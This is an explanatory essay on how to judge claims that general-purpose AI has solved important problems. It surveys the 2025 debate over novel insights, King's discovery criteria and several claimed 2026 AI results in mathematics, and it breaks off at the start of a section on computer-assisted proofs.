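# Has General-Purpose AI Solved Important Problems, and How Can a Claimed AI Breakthrough Be Judged?

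## What does it mean to say that an AI has solved an important problem?

Computers have contributed to scientific discovery for about sixty years. DENDRAL, developed at Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s, worked out the structures of molecules from chemical measurements. Adam, a later robot for yeast genetics, chose experiments to separate competing hypotheses, ran them, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026), who helped build Adam, considers it the first machine to find new scientific knowledge in this way.

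Since 2025, most claims have instead been about general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which were not designed for the specific problem and were trained on much of what people have published. This makes the claims harder to judge, because a system that correctly answers an unsolved question may have worked out the answer, found it in a forgotten paper, or pieced it together from hints in the user's instructions.

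### The systems in question

General-purpose AI is AI that people can use for many kinds of tasks without rebuilding it for each one. The *International AI safety report 2025* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) gives writing, coding, translating and generating images as examples. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Few people dispute that narrow AI has solved important problems. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize. The argument is about whether general-purpose systems have done so too. The border between the two is not sharp, because engineers can use a general model as one component of a system built for a single problem.

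Most general-purpose AI today is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes its answers by predicting them piece by piece. The programmer Simon Willison gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of systems that use such models. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as code, search or a proof checker. It can split a goal into smaller tasks, run a program, check the output and change its plan. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described agents as increasingly capable and reliable, though still prone to basic errors.

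Predicting text is only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a verifier marks each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the reasoning behind the successful attempts becomes more likely. A verifier is any procedure that tests a proposed answer, such as a proof checker, an experiment or an expert referee. Training on this scale requires one that is fast and automatic. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* explains that this is why the typical subjects are mathematics and code, where a fixed procedure can decide whether an answer is right. Language models have therefore had their most intensive practice on problems whose answers can be checked quickly and automatically. According to *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, it was still unclear after two years of trying whether the skill carries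 over to tasks without a verifier.

### The 2025 dispute over novel insights

The best-known form of the sceptical question comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why language models have not made discoveries when they have memorized more than any person could. He argued that a moderately intelligent human with that much in memory would surely notice, say, that two separately studied symptoms point to one cure. When Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) appeared in February, Patel reported that nobody had given a good answer. In April, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, he asked the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo why models could not use their advantage "to make a single new discovery". His example was a researcher who connected magnesium deficiency with migraine. King traces this kind of work, called literature-based discovery, to Don Swanson,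 who in 1986 linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, although no publication had joined the two.

Alexander replied that humans mostly fail this test too. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", yet few notice the common root until they see it in a dictionary. Such connections are easy to check but hard to find, because the number of possible combinations grows explosively. Patel countered with the example of David Anthony, who inferred from shared words for "wheel" and "cart" that the speakers of many Indian and European languages had a common linguistic ancestor, about a decade before genetic evidence pointed the same way. Alexander answered that Anthony had good heuristics and years of thought, and that nobody had seriously set a model to search in a comparable way. Kokotajlo added that initial training on text does little to reward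 finding such connections, so their absence was weak evidence of what a model trained to find them could do. That point fits what followed in mathematics, where a training signal was available. It is weaker for medicine, and Kokotajlo conceded that a training environment for new discoveries would be hard to set up.

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, made the charge more bluntly. Wyeth wrote that language models had "never done anything important" and had produced "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science. The AI researcher Abram Demski quoted this and asked readers for counterexamples, offering a rumour as the first. A chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis had reportedly asked a model for help, and it proposed a cause and a modified setup. The setup worked, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online. Demski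 concluded that, if the story was true, models had produced at least one novel insight.

The candidates that readers offered ran into a different objection each time:

- An immunologist reported that OpenAI's o1-pro had produced a novel idea for immunotherapy. Nobody had shown that the idea worked, and the immunologist was a known enthusiast.
- Google's AI co-scientist generated five hypotheses, one of which matched a result that a research team had reached but not published. With five guesses, a sceptic answered, one is likely to sound right to people who already know the answer. The team had also published a related finding and given it to the system.
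- FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, used a language model to write millions of programs, a few of which built a record-sized "cap set", a collection of points with no three in a line. Here the objection was that the model had served as a program generator inside a larger machine, which its engineers could not simply keep running to get more theorems.
- Three mathematicians credited models with an interesting conjecture and a more elegant proof of it. But the humans had proved the result first, and had picked the good proof out of many bad ones.

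Another participant thought the search was misdirected, because some model had surely produced an insight by chance. The participant cared whether anyone could get a model to generate good ideas, and recognize them as good, at the rate of a human scientist. This is a better test of a technology, but it is not the one Wyeth had proposed, and it was fair to reply that a single case refutes a claim that something has never happened. Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose.

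Later in 2025, Wyeth listed the reasons that reports of such proofs kept disappointing: the model had only written code to enumerate cases or improve a bound; an expert had guided it for so long that nobody could tell which of them was leading the work; the result was not new; or no one seemed to care about it.

RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025) responded to a statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that top scientists credited the company's latest models with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". It set AlphaFold and similar systems aside as impressive but narrow computation and looked for a new concept, the sort of idea that makes a listener say "I get it now". It found no examples from language models. The commentary predicted that for several years some experts would call a result groundbreaking and others would call it obvious, partly because "useful"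 and "novel" are fuzzy words, and partly because researchers who pass ideas back and forth with a model cannot easily divide the credit afterwards.

In mathematics, AI progressed faster than the forecast. By May 2026 an OpenAI model had refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős that human experts had mostly tried to prove, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. AI has now passed the bar Wyeth set in 2025. Some sceptics had changed their views before the refutation. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt, a mathematician, on a bet he made in March 2025 at odds of three to one. He bet that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. By February 2026 he expected to lose.

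### The parts of the claim

Litt's wager specifies a level of quality, a degree of independence, a cost, a date and a judge, all of which are missing from the sentence "AI has solved an important problem." That sentence also contains at least seven separate claims.

The answer has to be correct, and it has to address the question that specialists asked. A correct proof may establish a weaker statement, or rely on a mistake in the problem's written statement. The answer also has to be new. A language model's answer may not be new because of contamination, which is the presence of the answer, or most of it, in the training data or in search results. Finally, the AI has to have done the work itself. Autonomy is the share of the work, from choosing the problem to checking the answer, that the AI did without human direction, and it is a matter of degree.

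A claim about an AI's success rate must also count the attempts that nobody announces. The rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, so a single success is compatible with almost any rate. A problem still counts as solved when the rate is low, but a user has less reason to expect the next attempt to succeed.

Importance depends on what a research community values, and definitions of discovery differ widely in how much importance they require. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a rewritten algorithm that runs faster. METR, which evaluates AI systems, needs a broad definition because it is looking for changes in the overall rate of discovery. RAND gave natural selection and curved spacetime as examples of a new conceptual idea, and pointed out that anyone can produce a correct new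 fact by combining a few known ones. Two people using these definitions could agree on all of a year's results and still disagree about whether AI had discovered much.

People usually leave the last of the seven unstated. They care about a solved problem partly as a sign of what else the system can do, and that inference needs separate evidence.

An invented case shows how a claimed solution can meet some criteria and not others. A company sets a model to work on 400 open problems, meaning questions that specialists have stated publicly and nobody is known to have answered, and then announces that AI has solved a forty-year-old problem about colouring networks. A proof checker accepts the proof, and the theorem matches the problem stated in the original paper, so the result is correct and answers the intended question. A month later, a reader finds a lemma in a 1994 conference volume from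 which the theorem follows in two lines. The answer was not new, although no specialist knew that, and nobody can establish whether the volume was in the training data. The company's records show that after three failed runs an employee told the model which method to try. The other 399 problems remain open, so the success rate is 0.25 per cent. Only two papers had ever cited the question. As for general ability, the episode shows that the model can complete a hard argument in one area of mathematics once somebody has told it which method to try.

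The company could defend its headline, but a critic could also reasonably call it misleading. If the 1994 lemma did not exist, the result would be new, but the AI's work would be no more autonomous and the result no more important. By contrast, a false proof of a famous conjecture would be worthless, even though a correct one would be important.

### King's criteria for machine discovery

The most developed published standard is King's proposal for the Nobel Turing Challenge, an effort to build AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. The system would have to make a novel and important discovery, and contribute the decisive idea instead of retrieving it. King also asks for a high and clearly documented level of autonomy, compelling empirical or formal evidence, and a result that survives independent replication or verification. The system must communicate the result and its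 limitations, and the achievement should be repeatable on more than one problem.

| Part of the claim | King's criterion | Evidence King asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Compelling evidence and independent verification | Independent experiment, observation or proof |
| Answers the question asked | None of its own; the claimed scope must match the evidence | A question fixed and recorded before anyone knows the result |
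| New | Novelty | A comprehensive search of earlier work, including patents and databases |
| The machine's work | Causal contribution and documented autonomy | A complete log of human interventions and of where each idea came from |
| Typical, not selected | Repeatability | Success on more than one problem |
| Important | Significance | Assessment by independent experts and by later science |
| Evidence of general ability | Generality | Performance in new domains and on new tasks |

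The table has no row for faithful communication because an announcement can misstate any of the seven parts. King also scores efficiency, safety and whether an explanation improves human understanding. These are reasonable demands on a machine scientist, but they go beyond whether it solved a problem.

Causal contribution is the hardest of these criteria to judge. King would give an AI substantive credit if it generated the essential hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, and produced the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have occurred without this work. The last condition is far too weak alone because, as someone remarked in the 2025 debate, a discovery might not have happened without a search engine either. The other conditions tie credit to the ideas themselves, but outsiders can test them only with a record of prompts, intermediate hypotheses,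 failed attempts and human corrections, which companies do not always release. When OpenAI announced the refutation of Erdős's conjecture, outside experts could study the mathematics, but Scientific American noted that they had seen only an edited version of the model's train of thought.

Repeatability is a weaker requirement than it looks, because a system that solved three problems out of three thousand would meet it, as would one that solved three out of four. But elsewhere in the survey, King insists that analysts weigh the complete search and not only the result selected from it. Statisticians apply the same rule to experiments with many variables. If it were applied to AI breakthroughs, a company would have to publish how many problems it attempted as well as how many it solved.

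## Which open problems in mathematics and computer science has AI solved?

The refutation of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 was the first in a series of results that reached the Riemann hypothesis by November. The table below lists the best-known results by date, but it is far from complete. For example, it omits a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 that Liam Price settled with GPT-5.4 Pro and that METR had counted by August.

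The answers include proofs, which show that a statement holds in every case; counterexamples, which refute a general claim with one case where it fails; and algorithms, which are step-by-step methods of computing something. Much of the checking relied on Lean, a type of software called a proof assistant. People or AI systems write a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks every step.

| Problem | Years open | Date solved (2026) | System | Kind of answer | How checked |
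|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem (Erdős's conjecture) | 80 | 20 May | Internal OpenAI model | Counterexample | Outside mathematicians read and rewrote the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture, dimension three and above | 87 | 19 July | Claude Fable, with Levent Alpöge | Counterexample | Hand calculation, Lean, Isabelle |
| Existence of a non-sofic group | 27 | 1 August | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | Construction | Lean; mathematicians built further examples |
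| Navier–Stokes: can a smooth flow blow up? | 26 as a prize problem | 8 September with an outside force; 20 November without | OpenAI agents; then Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster with heavy AI use | Proof that it can | Computer-checked proofs |
| OpenAI's October results, including faster matrix multiplication | Varies | October | OpenAI models | Several kinds | Outside researchers re-proved the matrix method |
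| Riemann hypothesis, in its generalized form | 167 for the original | 20 November | Internal Anthropic model, with Alpöge | Proof | Lean |
| Minimum spanning trees in deterministic linear time | Decades | 23 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, with three researchers | Algorithm | The three researchers verified it |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 57 since the first improvement | 24 November | OpenAI model | Algorithm and matching lower bound | Lean, plus the outside proof of the algorithm |
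| Invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces | More than 70 | 2 December | Internal Claude model | Counterexample | Anthropic's researchers, Lean, an outside rebuild |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize question is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. Live Science's September 2026 article *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the September proof in 88 hours, and that researchers dispute the credit. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the November proofs. The fluid results came with papers that people can read, while the Riemann proof consisted only of a very large amount of Lean code. Three months earlier, a Claude model had tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, although it improved a bound on a related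 question (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026).

### The unit distance problem

One problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 such pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair uses two points.

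In 1946 Paul Erdős found more unit pairs in the grid by choosing a different distance as the unit. On a grid of whole-number points, a step of 1 across and 8 up has length √65, because 1 + 64 = 65. A step of 4 across and 7 up has the same length, because 16 + 49 = 65. These steps can go in 16 directions, so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives a large grid of n points nearly 8n unit pairs instead of 2n.

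Larger grids have room for numbers that can be written as the sum of two squares in even more ways. The count then grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this must happen in every arrangement. The best upper bound anyone had proved, from 1984, was weaker, at roughly n^(4/3).

The model's arrangements do better, with at least n^(1 + δ) unit pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny at any practical size, since even with 10^100 points, the factor n^0.014 is only about 25. But the gain refutes the conjecture because δ stays the same as n grows.

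Erdős's grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with numbers from larger systems called algebraic number fields, in which each number has many complex coordinates instead of one. Some of these numbers have size 1 in every coordinate, so adding such a number to a point moves it exactly one unit in each coordinate. Each coordinate is an ordinary plane, so the old and new points are still one unit apart when only one coordinate is kept. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, explains the construction.

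The gain comes from using more and more coordinates. As an invented example, if each extra coordinate multiplied the number of points by 100 and the number of unit pairs by 110, f coordinates would give 100^f points and 110^f pairs. The number of pairs would then be the number of points raised to the power of about 1.02, however large f became. The hard part is finding an infinite family of number fields in which the pairs keep growing faster than the points. Number theorists already had the tools to build such families, but had not applied them to this problem.

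In the companion paper, Thomas Bloom explains why people had missed this. A mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough of their theory to finish the argument. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof, so Bloom counts the result as a solved $500 problem.

Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. He had first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture, and was relieved to learn it was a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to require a major new idea. In November, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which made that distinction less reassuring.

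Another doubt is how much the new model added. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, the mathematician Xiao Ma got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the disproof. Ma told it that a disproof was known, asked for some profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one. This weakens the case that only a much stronger model could have found the disproof, though it doesn't make the result less new or correct. But telling the model that a disproof was known gave it a valuable hint, since most experts believed the conjecture.

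*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) also applies number fields to a related question. It credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive idea that improved an exponent from 4/5 to 2/3, the best possible value.

### The Jacobian conjecture, checked by hand

A polynomial map can be a rule that takes three numbers (x, y, z) and returns three numbers, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant at a point is, roughly, the factor by which the map scales the volume of a tiny region there. If the determinant is not zero, the map does not flatten the region, and it sends nearby points to different points.

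In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant of a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. If so, the map could never send two different points to the same place. Other kinds of map can do this by wrapping around. A thread wound around a spool never doubles back, but points far apart on the thread end up at the same place on the rim.

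The counterexample fits on three lines. In the notation of What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog, with x, y and z for the three variables, the outputs are:

- A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Refuting the conjecture requires showing that the determinant is a non-zero constant and that two points have the same image. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes, so A = −1/4, B = 0 and C = 0.

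At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy = −1/2 and 4 + 3xy = −1/2. The outputs are:

- A = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- B = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. It also sends a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place.

The determinant takes a little calculus. For any point where x is not zero, let s = 1/x and t = y + 1/x, and keep C as the third variable. Then y = t − s and z = 5s² − 3st − Cs³. After these substitutions most of the terms cancel, leaving:

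- A = t² + st − Ct³
- B = 4t + 2s − 3Ct²
- C = C

The map now has two steps, from (x, y, z) to (s, t, C) and from there to (A, B, C). When one map follows another, their determinants multiply.

In the step from (x, y, z) to (s, t, C), s depends only on x, and t only on x and y. The determinant is therefore x, the product of three rates of change: −1/x² for s as x changes, 1 for t as y changes, and −x³ for C as z changes.

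The step from (s, t, C) to (A, B, C) leaves C unchanged, so its determinant depends only on the rates of change of A and B with s and t. The determinant is t(4 − 6Ct) − 2(2t + s − 3Ct²), which simplifies to −2s, or −2/x.

The full determinant is x × (−2/x) = −2. The substitution does not work at x = 0, but the determinant is a polynomial, so if it equals −2 wherever x is not zero, it must also equal −2 at x = 0. This completes the refutation in three dimensions. Cook points out in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that the map also gives a counterexample in any higher dimension if the extra variables are left unchanged. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

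Anyone who remembers some calculus can check this in minutes, without trusting Anthropic, its model or a proof assistant. Finding the map was much harder. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 adjustable coefficients, but their determinant can have degree 18, with 1,329 non-constant terms that must all vanish. A blind search would therefore have been unlikely to succeed.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the map on a Sunday afternoon, and a check in the proof assistant Lean was complete by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified it in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, said in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) that one could see the answer was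 right, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

Tao explained much of the result in a post two days after the announcement. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different roots is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, so it remains clear which root belonged to the linear polynomial. The multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally. The remaining step is to restrict the inputs to a set that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify by calculation that one choice of set works, but he had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

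### The non-sofic group

A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be done one after another, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. Its multiplication table shows, for any two operations, the single operation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. The most concrete examples are groups of permutations, which rearrange a finite set of objects.

A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite piece of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic. Mathematicians had proved several general conjectures only for sofic groups, so a positive answer would have extended those results to all countable groups. The Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest notes that nobody had found a non-sofic group in more than 25 years.

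OpenAI's model constructed a non-sofic group from the binary Leavitt algebra, a number-like system that has the same structure as two copies of itself. *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (Fournier-Facio, 2026) identifies the key step, which builds on earlier work by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom. If a sofic group G contains a smaller group J in a particular position, then every finite piece of J's multiplication table must appear exactly in some finite group.

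The proof uses Thompson's group V as J, because V cannot meet this condition. V is infinite, but a finite list of equations determines its entire table. If a finite group reproduced a large enough piece of the table, it would satisfy those equations too, and V would have a structure-preserving map into it. V is also simple, which means any such map either keeps all of V's elements distinct or sends them all to a single element. A finite group cannot contain infinitely many distinct elements, and a map that merges them all cannot reproduce the table. The larger group G is therefore not sofic.

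This was one of ten results that OpenAI released together. Another disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, the claim that certain groups are uniquely determined by an associated algebra of operators. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Lean proofs of all ten contain no unproved steps. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000.

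Within weeks, mathematicians were using the argument. Fournier-Facio kept the key step but replaced the Leavitt algebra, and obtained examples in which repeating any operation other than "do nothing" never leads back to the starting point. In October, *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (Sandhu and Thom, 2026) added one from a much-studied class of groups. An AI had generated the construction, and Thom worked through it to make it readable. These follow-ups add to the evidence from the Lean check because they show that specialists understand why the method works.

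### Matrix multiplication and minimum spanning trees

A matrix is a table of numbers, and much of scientific computing consists of multiplying matrices. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices calculates n² entries with n multiplications each, so it takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on large matrices, by splitting each into four blocks and then repeatedly splitting the blocks the same way. Doubling n then increases the work sevenfold instead of eightfold, which lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.8074.

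The exponent cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. Progress towards 2 had almost stopped. According to METR, the record reached 2.3755 in 1990, and six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024, to 2.371339. Humans proved all of these improvements. In August 2026, METR saw no sign that AI had accelerated this work.

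In October, OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with exponent 9/4 (2.25), which lowered the exponent about fifty times as much as all the earlier progress since 2010. On 24 November the company released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier describes in the November 2026 article *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4. Proving the upper bound requires only one algorithm and a count of its steps, but proving the lower bound requires ruling out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, so a lucky guess could not have settled it.

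With the new exponent, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 for the previous record. Computers won't necessarily multiply matrices faster as a result, because the exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become enormous, and a method with a better exponent can be slower at every size people use.

The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, such as towns that can be joined by cables of different prices. A simple method is to go through the possible cables from cheapest to most expensive and buy each one unless it would close a loop. This always gives the right answer, but sorting the cables by price takes more than linear time, meaning the work grows faster than the number of cables.

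No method can be faster than linear time, since it has to look at every cable. Researchers had known since the 1990s that an algorithm that makes random choices could run in linear time on average. The open question was whether a deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices, could also run in linear time. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that does on 23 November 2026. Scott Aaronson's blog post of that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

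### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation, a smaller space that the rotation maps into itself. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians use such lines to break complicated transformations into simple pieces.

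The question was whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The standard example of such a space consists of infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. An operator is bounded if it cannot stretch any list by more than some fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if the operator maps it into itself, and closed if it contains the limits of its own convergent sequences. For example, the shift operator moves every entry one place to the right and puts a zero in front. It maps no line into itself, but the lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace, because the shift turns each of them into another such list.

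Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem. Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved in 1954 that every operator in one important class has a nontrivial invariant subspace, and Victor Lomonosov widened the class in 1973. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no such subspace in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has one, but they withdrew their paper after a gap came to light within days. Enflo posted another claimed proof of the same result in 2023, but specialists never confirmed it.

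Not every operator has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a counterexample. From any list except the all-zero list, one can get as close as one likes to every other list in the space by applying this operator repeatedly and combining the results.

The operator is the limit of a sequence of simpler ones. Each of these extends an operator that acts on a finite-dimensional space and sends every vector to zero when applied enough times, and these spaces grow along the sequence. The proof then assumes that the limit has an invariant subspace and derives a contradiction.

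While working on the problem, Claude read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results, which concerned hyperinvariant subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant if every operator that commutes with the original one maps it into itself. An operator can lack these and still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so OpenAI had solved an easier problem. Its construction kept blocks of the operator apart with projections that commute with the operator. Any such projection gives the operator an invariant subspace, but the harder problem calls for an operator with none. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small disturbances.

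Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and the company released it with a Lean version. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt that version from its source files and ran it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the Lean theorem is about Hilbert spaces rather than Banach spaces, for which Enflo and Read had already found counterexamples in the 1980s.

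## How were claimed solutions checked before AI could produce them?

Until the 1970s, the only way to check a mathematical proof was for other specialists to read it. This could take years, and readers sometimes missed errors. Later, some proofs relied on calculations too long for anyone to read, and some developers credited their programs with making discoveries.

### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

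Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles of Princeton announced a proof in Cambridge on 23 June 1993, after seven years of secret work. *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures* (Rubin and Silverberg, 1994) explains that he directly claimed to have proved a large part of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which links equations called elliptic curves to highly symmetric functions called modular forms. Ken Ribet had already shown that a counterexample to Fermat would produce an elliptic curve with no matching modular form.

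About two hundred people applauded the announcement, but nobody found the gap until referees read the manuscript line by line. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), a journal editor divided the 200 pages among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, spent two months checking his part with a colleague, Luc Illusie. Whenever they could not follow a step, Katz emailed Wiles, who supplied a fix. In late August, one of Wiles's answers did not satisfy them. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, but Wiles's method did not establish one.

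Wiles told few people about the gap. Other mathematicians asked for a draft so they could try to repair any error, but he did not want to share the credit. He eventually asked a former student, Richard Taylor, for help, and in September 1994 he saw that an approach he had abandoned three years earlier would work. Faltings (1995) wrote in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that the new argument "does not close this gap but circumvents it". The proof appeared in 1995. In August 2026 Claude wrote a complete Lean version in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

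### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

The Poincaré conjecture is that a finite three-dimensional space with no edge is a three-dimensional sphere, possibly deformed, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Richard Hamilton proposed proving it with Ricci flow, an equation that evens out the curvature of a space much as heat spreads through metal. But the flow can pinch a space until the equation breaks down. Grigori Perelman showed how to cut out the pinched regions and continue the flow.

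Perelman posted his argument online in three short papers in 2002 and 2003 and never sent them to a journal. Three pairs of mathematicians then wrote out the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott published notes as they worked, and reported that some statements were incorrect and some arguments incomplete, but that Perelman's own methods could fix them all. John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book, and Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published an account of more than 300 pages. Cao and Zhu later acknowledged using an argument of Kleiner and Lott's without credit.

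In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, and in March 2010 it awarded Perelman the prize. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the award came more than seven years after the first posting. Perelman declined it, objecting that Hamilton had not received a share, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

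### The Clay rules and the 2026 results

The Clay Mathematics Institute's current rules for the Millennium Prize date from 2018. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must first appear in a "qualifying outlet", normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, during which the solution must survive rigorous examination and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. To judge acceptance, the institute may consider how much independent researchers have published about the solution, which conferences have discussed it and what awards it has received.

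The institute decides only then whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. It does not accept solutions sent to it directly, gives no reasons for its decisions and keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years. It can relax the requirements for a journal if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct.

A solution must also fit the problem's official description. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations used an outside force, which the description allows. Scientific American observed that this solved the problem as written, but perhaps not as many experts imagined it. The November proof uses no outside force, which removes that doubt.

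The Clay Mathematics Institute has not announced a prize for either Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis. In September it wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and described its process as deliberately unhurried (*Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026)). On 4 December it called the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said it would follow the effort to reach a rigorous human understanding. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute concedes that formal verification was far less developed when the rules were written, but maintains that their principles of correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding still hold.

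A million lines of checked code can settle the first without contributing much to the second. Because of the two-year wait, neither result could win the prize before late 2028, even if mathematicians are certain it is right. A prize is therefore a poor test of whether somebody has solved a problem. It is better suited to dividing credit, because the rules direct the institute to consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights. That will matter for Navier–Stokes, because Tristan Buckmaster insists the key ideas behind the September proof came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize.

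### Proofs that relied on computers

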